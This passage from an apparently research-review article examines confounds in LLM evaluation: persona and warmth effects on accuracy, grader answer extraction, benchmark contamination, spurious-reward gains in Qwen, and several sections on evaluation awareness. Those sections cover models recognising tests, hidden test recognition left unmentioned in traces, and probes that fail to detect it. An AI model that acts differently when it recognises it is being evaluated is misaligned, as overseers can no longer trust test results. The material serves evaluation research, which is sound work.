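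| Model | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

On these tasks, training on ordinary replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. The warm training lowered it slightly more for two of the three models.

This result and the cold-training result could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their three largest models. Their Llama-8b, which Shi and colleagues also used, had no cold version and was the model whose MMLU score fell. Small models may forget things when trained on almost any chat data, especially ten times as much of it, while larger models may be harmed mainly by the warm style. The controls also differ. Shi and colleagues' original replies came from the version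 of ChatGPT in use when users shared the conversations, so the two training sets differ in the source of the text as well as its tone. A better control would have one model rewrite every reply twice, once warmly and once neutrally, at the same length.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth does have a drawback. They trained the models on 4,803 questions similar to the test tasks, with replies that were either all warm or varied in tone to suit the subject. Warm training now did little harm to factual accuracy. But on a test of honesty under pressure, the all-warm versions of the three models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than the mixed-tone versions. The mixed-tone set included firm replies to users who were wrong, so the gap is evidence for the benefit of training firmness at least as much as for the harm of warmth.

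### Expert personas

Telling a model that it is an expert should help if the persona lets the model use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine open models on 27 tasks, including every subject in MMLU-Pro. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. The gains were small. Moving the expert's field one step closer to the subject of the task, for example from unrelated to related, raised accuracy by 0.2 points on average, and each step towards a narrower speciality raised it by 0.8.

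In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found instead that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest description and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Because the longest description lowered accuracy more than the shortest, the extra text before the question could also explain the drop.

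Hu and colleagues found that, in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, every persona improved scores on open-ended reasoning, coding and science tasks, and an expert persona matched to the task did no better than a random one. They attribute the gain to the added context rather than to expertise. This explanation fits the data, but adding a passage with no persona would test it more directly.

Personas may affect what an answer contains more than whether it is right. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real requests that assigned a role, such as "as a data scientist", both with and without the role. An LLM judge found more expert detail in the answers of seven of the eight models when the role was included. Whether the answers were also judged more correct depended on which model was the judge. With the role, the share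 of replies that obeyed every explicit instruction, such as a sentence limit, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked these instructions, so the judge's preferences can't explain the fall.

The replies with a role also contained more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, but this difference disappeared after adjusting for length. Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator, because the role leads the model to write more, which gives it more chances to invent something. Users still receive more invented details when the model has a persona.

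### Names, favourite colours and places of origin

Persona details unrelated to the task are a useful comparison because they can't supply relevant knowledge. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of 12 names ("Your name is...") or one of six favourite colours. The worst of these personas lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in some cases.

Picking the worst of 12 exaggerates the effect. If names made no real difference and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of 12 would be about 2.4 points below average. Chance isn't the whole explanation, because 2.4 is far less than 30 points and a regression over all the personas also showed an average loss from irrelevant details. Some of the largest drops might be grading failures, if a persona led the model to format its answers differently.

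Cao, Sun and Yue (2026), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave models demographic personas before tasks such as card games and household planning. The largest drop was 26.2 points, from 71.2 to 45.0, when DeepSeek-V3 played cards as someone "from Africa". The persona was given in a short opening exchange in which the model also agreed to help, while the baseline had no such exchange.

It is hard to know how much of a drop in score is due to the persona. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.2 in the card game without a persona and averaged 67.4 across six racial and geographic personas, all of which lowered its score. The "from America" persona lowered it most, by 19 points to 59.1. About 11 of those points are the average loss across all six personas, which any opening exchange might have caused. The other 8 are specific to this persona, but each persona had only one wording, so they could come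 from the phrasing. DeepSeek-V3's scores varied much more between personas, from 45.0 to 77.0, so a loss common to all personas explains less of its results.

Other studies have also found that different personas move a model's score in the same direction. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points under each of ten personas, while another model lost five or six points under every one. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) gave models high or low levels of five personality traits. All ten versions did worse on hard reasoning tasks and better at following instructions. Because high and low extraversion changed scores in the same direction, extraversion is a poor explanation for the change.

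### Several wordings and a neutral text

The same persona can be worded in many ways, and a researcher who tests only one wording can't separate the effect of the character from the effect of the wording. Suppose a researcher writes four versions each of an expert persona, a friend persona and a neutral passage of the same length, and a model gets 65% of the questions right with no added text.

| Wording | Expert | Friend | Neutral passage |
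|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66% | 57% | 61% |
| Second | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Third | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| Fourth | 59% | 56% | 58% |
| **Average** | **62%** | **59%** | **60%** |

Testing only the first wording of each persona would put the expert 9 points ahead of the friend, and testing only the second would put the friend 3 points ahead. On average the expert leads by 3 points, but the standard deviation between wordings of the same persona is also about 3 points. The standard error of the lead is √(10/4 + 10/4), or 2.2 points, where 10 is the variance between wordings and 4 is the number of wordings of each persona, so the lead could easily be chance. More test questions wouldn't help much, because they would only measure these wordings more precisely. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 20 wordings of each persona.

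The neutral passage alone lowers accuracy by 5 points, which also changes the conclusion about the personas. Both seem harmful compared with no added text, with the expert scoring 3 points lower and the friend 6 points lower. Compared with the neutral passage, the expert scores 2 points higher and the friend 1 point lower.

Rewording a persona can change a score even when the character stays the same. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which used models to imitate people in experiments, three wordings of the same demographic persona differed by up to 13.3 points on the study's score. Different persona designs differed by more than the wordings did in all four comparisons, so wording doesn't always have the larger effect. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite consumer complaints in the styles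 of people of different ages, education and social status. In one system that proposed remedies, persona effects that held up across both rewriters explained only 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the particular paraphrase, the order of the options and random noise.

Persona effects can also change with the prompt's wording in ways that are hard to predict. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how 57 personal attributes changed models' answers to questions about opinions and decisions. After they reworded the prompt, re-estimating these effects gave better predictions than reusing the original estimates in all six models tested. None of these three studies measured benchmark accuracy, but there is no obvious reason why accuracy would be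 unaffected.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) has good neutral controls. It gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about historical figures and measured how far the model took on beliefs from the figure's era. The effect was 0.88 with the right biography, 0.67 with facts about other figures, and 0.33 with general-knowledge text of the same length and layout. So over a third of the apparent persona effect occurred with no persona in the text.

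Neutral passages need several versions too, because no text is perfectly neutral. Even Akimitsu's irrelevant red herrings lowered accuracy by 12 points. A passage can also raise accuracy unintentionally. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a detailed prompt to be warm, its GSM8K score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%. They suggest that the prompt's detail helped the model organise its reasoning, since warmth alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 26 points.

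### Can training and prompting explain the disagreements?

Whether a persona is trained or prompted can explain some differences in the size of the effect. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, the same models generally lost more accuracy from warmth training than from warmth instructions. Training changes the model itself, while a prompt's effect is limited by what the model has already learned about how to answer. But the loss from prompting may instead have been smaller because the prompted replies were less warm.

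The main disagreements are between studies that used the same method. Ibrahim et al. and Shi et al. both trained their models but disagree about whether warmth or the training data reduced accuracy. Luz de Araujo et al. and Hu et al. both used prompts but disagree about whether expert personas are harmless. Differences in model size, test and persona wording are more plausible explanations than differences in method.

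An experiment could separate the effect of the method from that of the character by prompting one model with warm and neutral versions of the same persona text, and training two copies of that model, one on warm rewrites of a set of replies and the other on neutral rewrites. The researchers would adjust the strength of the warm prompt until people rated the replies it produced as warm as those of the warm-trained copy. For each method, they would then subtract the warm version's accuracy from the neutral version's. If the drop is larger for training than for prompting, the method matters. Running the experiment on both an 8-billion-parameter model and a much larger one would also test whether size explains why the two warmth studies disagree.

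## Answer format: missed answers and signs that a model recognises a test

A persona, or any other difference in style, can lower a model's score if it makes the final answer harder for the grader to find. Format can also distort measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because test questions usually look different from ordinary requests.

### Three ways to read a multiple-choice answer

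Multiple-choice tests ought to be easy to grade, since the answer is a single letter. Graders find that letter in three main ways:

- Option probabilities: the prompt ends with "Answer:", and the grader takes the letter that the model considers most likely to come next. The model writes nothing, so this doesn't work if it is supposed to reason first.
- Pattern matching: a program searches the model's text for set phrases such as "the correct answer is C".
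- A reader model: a second language model, trained for the purpose, reads the text and reports which option the first model chose.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about deserts to show how scoring methods can disagree. The model describes low rainfall and concludes that the most probable answer "may be C", which is right. A person and the reader model both identify C as the model's answer. Pattern matching finds no answer because "may be" isn't on its list of phrases, and scoring by option probabilities gives A because the model assigns that option the highest probability.

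The researchers gave eight small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) the questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Four people read 1,000 of the responses and recorded the answer each response gave, if any. The table shows how well each method agreed with the four readers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Prompt | Option probabilities | Pattern matching | Reader model | Between people |
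|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Reason, then answer | – | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Answer in a fixed format | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Five examples first | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

All the methods work well when the model writes little more than an answer letter, and worst when it reasons first, as it does in nearly every study of reasoning traces. Pattern matching found no answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning, even though the prompt specified the exact wording of the last line, compared with 0.6% of responses to the fixed-format prompt.

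These misses can change the apparent effect of reasoning. The next table shows how accuracy changed when the models reasoned first instead of answering immediately in the fixed format.

| Model | Change by pattern matching | Change by reader model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.1 points | +3.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −5.4 | +0.6 |
| Average of all eight | −0.1 | +2.3 |

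The reader model's results suggest that reasoning makes almost no difference to three of these models, and that the losses measured by pattern matching come from answers the program failed to find. A researcher who used pattern matching would conclude that reasoning harms these models.

The reader model also makes errors, and they tend to raise scores. People found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 reasoned responses, for reasons such as contradictions in the text or the 512-token limit. A reader should report that these have no answer, but it may choose one anyway. Molfese and colleagues tested this with text that listed the options and stated only that one was correct. With one wording, the larger of their two reader models picked an option for 59% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68% of its picks were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It had evidently begun to solve the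 questions itself. Part of the 2.3-point gain from reasoning could therefore be credit for answers that the tested models never gave.

Larger models probably follow format instructions better, so they may have fewer missed answers. But even when the average miss rate is low, the rate can differ a lot between styles, and that difference affects the link between style and accuracy.

### A ten-point link from missed answers

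Suppose a model writes in two styles, terse and chatty, and is right 70% of the time in both. The grader finds the final answer in 99% of the terse responses and 85% of the chatty ones, and it marks a missing answer as wrong. If it misses right and wrong answers equally often, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × share of answers found

This gives a measured accuracy of 0.70 × 0.99 = 69.3% for the terse style and 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% for the chatty one. The chatty style seems to lower accuracy by almost ten points, although it has no effect on whether the model is right. Comparing responses to the same question doesn't remove this error, because on every question the grader misses correct answers more often when the response is chatty.

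Dropping the responses in which the grader found no answer would fix this example, since 70% of the remaining responses are right in each style. But it fails if the grader misses wrong answers more often than right ones, as it might if the model rambles when it is stuck. Suppose that 12 of the 15 answers missed per 100 chatty responses are wrong and 3 are right. Of the 85 responses that remain, 67 are right, or 79%, so this selection effect makes the chatty style look nine points more accurate than the terse one.

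It is safer to report the miss rate for each style and calculate the range of possible accuracies. In the original example, the chatty style's accuracy must be between 59.5%, if every missed answer was wrong, and 74.5%, if every one was right. The terse style's accuracy must be between 69.3% and 70.3%. The ranges overlap, so either style could be the more accurate one. Having people read the responses with missed answers would narrow the ranges, and this is manageable even for the chatty style, where there are 15 in every 100.

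Missed answers can also reduce a model's reward during training, as they may have done with the group-solution tags in Kim and colleagues' dialogues. This is one reason a reward for format alone can raise a model's measured accuracy.

### Test questions and chat messages

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test will give misleading results. Some researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use.

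*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built its detectors from the average difference between a model's activations in testing and deployment contexts. One of its testing prompts is a question about whether the model knows it is being evaluated, with the options "(A) Yes (B) No". The study compared its detectors with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, but a test question can differ from a chat message in many other ways, such as having lettered options or being a self-contained word problem with one numerical answer. If every test prompt in the data has such a format and no ordinary prompt does, a detector can succeed by recognising the format.

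Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing purpose with layout. The resulting four groups of prompts were:

- Test purpose, benchmark layout: questions from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions.
- Ordinary use, free-form layout: the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared.
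- Test purpose, free-form layout: the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- Ordinary use, benchmark layout: ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Messages that didn't suit such a layout were left out.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova therefore sampled chat messages to match the benchmark questions' length distribution, which left 1,076 of each. The detectors used Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt.

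The standard detector was trained only on the first two groups, so purpose and layout always changed together. The paired detector was trained on 80% of the prompts in all four groups and tested on the rest. The table shows how often each detector classified a prompt as a test.

| Purpose | Layout | Standard detector | Paired detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
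| Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Changing the layout from free-form to benchmark raises the share that the standard detector classifies as tests by 97 points on average, while changing the purpose from ordinary use to test raises it by only 2. For the paired detector, the layout change raises the share by 3 points and the purpose change raises it by 96. Results were similar at all the layers tested.

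Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite chat messages in an academic tone without changing their layout. The standard detector classified almost none of these as tests, so formal language doesn't explain its errors.

### Problems with the rewritten prompts

In the first version of the rewritten prompts, DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in an answer, and the standard detector classified only 55–70% of the rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. The filled-in answers had made the detector look less dependent on layout than it was.

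A harder problem is that rewriting a prompt may change its purpose as well as its layout. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a budget doesn't give it four lettered answers to choose from, so a careful human reader might well take the rewritten request for a test too. The "ordinary use" label is based on where the content came from, which neither the model nor the detector is given. People who didn't know the rewritten prompts' origin could have sorted them to show how many still passed for ordinary requests.

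The MuTual prompts have the opposite problem. Each is only the opening line of a dialogue, without the rest or the question about it, so it contains little that would identify it as part of a test. The standard detector's 0% on this group is therefore weak evidence of failure, because a perfect detector of recognisable tests might also score 0%.

For the same reason, the paired detector's score of 100% is suspicious, because it probably learned to recognise the prompts' sources. Everyday dialogue differs from requests to a chatbot, and MuTual's opening lines are shorter. Among the prompts with a benchmark layout, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the ordinary ones and all the test ones came from published benchmarks, so recognising DeepSeek-V3's style would be enough to tell them apart. The held-out prompts came from the same sources, so evaluating the detector on them can't reveal the problem. Neither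 detector classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test.

The study therefore gives good evidence that a detector trained in the standard way can rely almost entirely on layout, at least in one model with 8 billion parameters. It gives much weaker evidence that paired training produces a detector that recognises purpose. A better test would use multiple-choice questions that real users typed, such as students' homework, and benchmark questions that several people reworded as casual requests. It would also include sources absent from the detector's training data.

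*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines detectors built differently, using the same task once with a sentence announcing a test and once with a sentence describing ordinary use. The two versions therefore don't differ in layout, but the results depend heavily on the choice of sentences. Across 36 pairs of sentences, the correlation between model size and apparent test awareness in four sizes of Qwen2.5 ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

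Layout can also confound evaluations of such detectors. Noël examined a widely used set of 400 prompts in which the test items are multiple-choice questions and the rest are real requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two almost perfectly (0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A detector can therefore do well on this set without detecting anything about evaluation.

### Asking the model directly

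Companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of their best models, so another approach is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) does this with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model answers up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone had a real need for the output. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

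The main result for each model is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Across 12 models, this probability ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best.

The results depend on which questions the researchers ask. GPT-5.4 almost never judged a set of software tasks to be tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but always did when asked about their origin. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts, because a fixed set lowered some models' results by up to 0.08.

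Li and colleagues also found a confound in the ordinary transcripts. Six models each judged coding sessions that the same six had produced, and which model produced a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like ordinary use. To find out why, the researchers kept only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply. The tasks from Opus 4.5's sessions now looked the most like tests, so its writing style must have made the sessions seem ordinary. They recommend using ordinary transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where there aren't enough, they adjust the scores slightly for the family that wrote the transcript and the type of interaction.

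Layout could also help the models tell these test transcripts from ordinary ones. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the ordinary ones, and the rest show a model working as an agent with tools. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent session ordinary would score 0.60. That is well below the score of 0.76, but finer features of layout, such as lettered options, could raise it.

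Answer layout, such as lettered options, is a confound when researchers want to know whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because layout can change how the model answers even if it does not recognise the test. If researchers instead want to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested, layout is a legitimate clue and a mediator, because the model may recognise the test through it. Researchers who removed it would underestimate the model's ability.

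### Detecting, answering and mentioning

An internal detector, a model's answer to a direct question and a spontaneous remark in its trace are three different measurements, and they can give conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a researcher who read only the traces would have concluded that awareness was falling.

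But a model that doesn't mention a test hasn't necessarily noticed it. It may be able to recognise a test when asked but never consider the possibility otherwise. Asking may also prompt the suspicion. Li and colleagues' measure depends only on which transcripts score higher, so it cancels out a general increase in suspicion, but not an increase that is larger for some kinds of transcript than for others.

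*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared an internal detector with spontaneous remarks about being tested in six open models. At its best layer, the detector distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, while an LLM judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. Across prompts, the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and in four models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. These results are consistent with hidden awareness, but the detector may have been responding to wording instead. All the prompts in this comparison also came from one honesty test, so neither measure varied much.

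These studies lack an independent record of when a model recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning the test in its trace. With a prompt reminding it of its trained identity, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, but to only 2.6% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 14.8% in ordinary chats. It apparently recognised tests mainly by their resemblance to exam questions, which fits Devbunova's results. None of the internal detectors they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear. The sign is an imperfect record, though, because the model may have learned to add it in response to a certain layout.

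A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied OpenAI agents that run into warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure substantially raised or lowered the rate, depending on whether the stated aim was correct. A link between awareness and behaviour may depend on what the model thinks the test is for, and none of the detectors measures that belief.

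### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from six benchmarks and asked 17 open models to choose the correct answer from the options alone. Most did much better than chance. Qwen2-72B got 48.8% right on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% without the passage and 89.2% with it.

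The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that models prefer certain positions, such as option A, and that the right answer happens to be there. If so, shuffling the options should have lowered the scores, but it hardly changed them. On ARC, the average fell from 38.4% to 38.2%.

The second possibility was that right answers are more familiar or attractive to the model. To test this, Cao and colleagues kept each right answer but replaced the wrong ones with wrong answers from other questions. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. That is still above chance, so the model does favour right answers to some extent regardless of the original alternatives, but much of its advantage depended on the original set of four options.

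The authors attribute most of the remainder to training overlap, with the models remembering these sets of options and their answers. In their most direct test, they trained Llama models on the questions from 15 subjects of a benchmark and then compared those subjects with 15 others. These are the scores without the question:

| Model and benchmark | Subjects trained on | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
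| Llama-3-8B, CMMLU (Chinese) | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |

Most of the gain was specific to the questions the model had seen, since both groups of subjects should have improved by similar amounts if training had mainly taught a general trick for guessing from the options. On MMLU, however, the other subjects also improved by almost nine points, so the model seems to have learned some general clues.

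The experiment shows that overlap can produce high scores without the question, but not how much of the 17 released models' performance came from overlap, because their training data are mostly unknown. Replacing the wrong options with ones from other questions doesn't settle this either, because it also removes clues in how the options relate to one another. For example, a question writer may create wrong answers by changing one detail of the right one. If the options are a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a green square, the red square has the most in common with the others and is a good guess. Replacing the wrong options removes this clue, whether or not the model had seen the original set.

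Cao and colleagues also propose removing questions that models can answer from the options alone. Their method shuffles the options four times and flags a question if a model picks the right answer at least twice. A model guessing at random would cause 26% of questions to be flagged. The pruned benchmark keeps only questions that none of the 17 models caused to be flagged, so each question has many chances to be removed by luck. After pruning, scores fell for nearly all the models, by an average of 23 points on HellaSwag. Some of this fall would occur even without any overlap, because the method removes questions that models tend to get right.

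Newer models can also answer questions from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models only the answer options for 400 legal questions, after screening the questions to make them hard to answer that way. GPT-5.6 still got 52.4% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 34.3%, while Amazon's Nova Pro was at chance with 25.5%. Five wordings of the prompt gave similar results, so the wording doesn't explain the differences between the models.

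A model that can choose the right option without seeing the question may not need its trace to answer correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy can then hide a benefit of checking or backtracking, because the model gets some questions right whatever it writes. Researchers who report a link between a behaviour and multiple-choice accuracy could run the same model on the options alone, then calculate the link separately for the questions it can and can't answer that way. Asking for a written answer instead would remove the clues in the options but make the answer harder for the grader to find.

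## Gains from random rewards: code-like reasoning and test questions seen in training

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about why some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks when training rewards them at random. One explanation is that the models tend to write code in their reasoning, and another is that they had already seen the test questions in training.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with reinforcement learning. In most of their runs, they replaced the usual reward for right answers with one that carried little or no information about which answers were right. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems beforehand. These are its gains after 300 training steps:

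| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matching the answer key | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Matching the original model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| Wrong | Matching a common answer that is incorrect | +24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format only | Putting anything at all in the answer box | +13.8 |

Training with rewards assigned at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse when the rewards were random, given for wrong answers, or based only on format.

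### Python that never runs

Before training, 65.0% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python code. The model had no way to run code, so it wrote the output itself. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, then the correct result, "output: 10.816653826391969", and then the exact answer, 3√13.

This code-like reasoning became more common as accuracy rose. With most rewards it reached about 90% of answers within 15 training steps. With random rewards it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. With correct rewards it also rose at first, but declined later as the model got better at reasoning in words.

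Shao and colleagues argue that training brings out a useful habit the model already has, which is writing code in its answers. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. (The paper's table gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) This comparison is across different questions, so difficulty could explain the gap. The model may write code mainly for questions that reduce to a simple calculation.

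The paper also follows the same questions through training, which removes that problem. After 150 steps with random rewards, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 69.0% on questions where the model had switched from words to code. It fell slightly, from 61.2% to 57.8%, on questions where the model used code both before and after training. These results fit the explanation well. But on the few questions that the model answered in words both times, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 93.9%, so training must have improved something besides the use of code.

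### Asking for code and discouraging it

To test whether code caused the gains, the researchers made models begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual prompt | Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The opening helped the two mathematics models and hurt the general ones. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers and was less accurate with code than without. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the mathematics models but barely improved the others.

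In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, putting meaningless Latin-style placeholder text around each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points, more than the 15 points from asking for Python. So part of the gain from the Python opening could come simply from changing a prompt that suited the model badly.

The same may be true of the random rewards. The model reached 68.8% with the placeholder text, 70.8% with random rewards, and 69% when Liu and colleagues gave it the question alone. These very different treatments produced scores within about two points of one another, which would make sense if each recovered ability that the usual prompt had hidden. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related concern that the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and several other papers differ from official or standardised results for the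 same models.

Shao and colleagues also discouraged code by rewarding an answer only if it met the reward's original condition and did not contain "python". The format-only reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as their explanation predicts. The wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 but less well on harder competition problems, so code can't be necessary for all of the gains. They suggest that training may also have reduced other faults, such as repetition.

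### How a coin toss can change a model

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. When rewards are random and most rewarded answers are right, most penalised answers are right too, so the updates towards and away from right answers cancel on average. The gains from random rewards therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be right.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at 50% has a band from 40% to 60%. The pushes from random rewards cancel out inside the band, but outside it they move the probability back towards the band on average. A token that starts at 90% has a band from 72% to 108%. Its probability cannot exceed 100%, so it can leave the band only at the bottom, where the average push is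 upwards. Over many rounds, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write, such as "Let's use Python".

With clipping turned off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. Results also varied greatly between runs, and some runs improved by chance. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues give clipping as the main explanation for the gains and present code-like reasoning as one example of a habit that clipping can strengthen.

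Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they argue that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This is a good reason to expect less harm, but it less clearly explains a gain of 21 points.

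### Finishing a question from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions in training. To check, they gave models the first part of each question and let them continue. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

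The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

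Llama completed very few of the questions, even though some have predictable endings that would help it too. The Qwen models' completion rates also drop to zero on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are too recent to have been in their training data. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained many of the older questions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each question's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. Answering from partial text is stronger evidence that a model saw the questions in training than picking the correct option without seeing the question, because the options can provide clues.

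Shao and colleagues' results on the two AIME exams fit this account. Random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But each exam has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question, and the two exams may differ in difficulty.

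The completion rates also make training overlap a more plausible explanation for Qwen's strange results on old HARP problems in the trace-length study, although HARP was not one of these six benchmarks.

### Arithmetic that nobody has seen before

If Qwen's gains came from remembered questions, random rewards should fail on new ones. Wu and colleagues therefore built RandomCalculation, a program that generates arithmetic problems from whole numbers up to 100 and from their squares, cubes and fractions. A five-step example is

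45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.000365...

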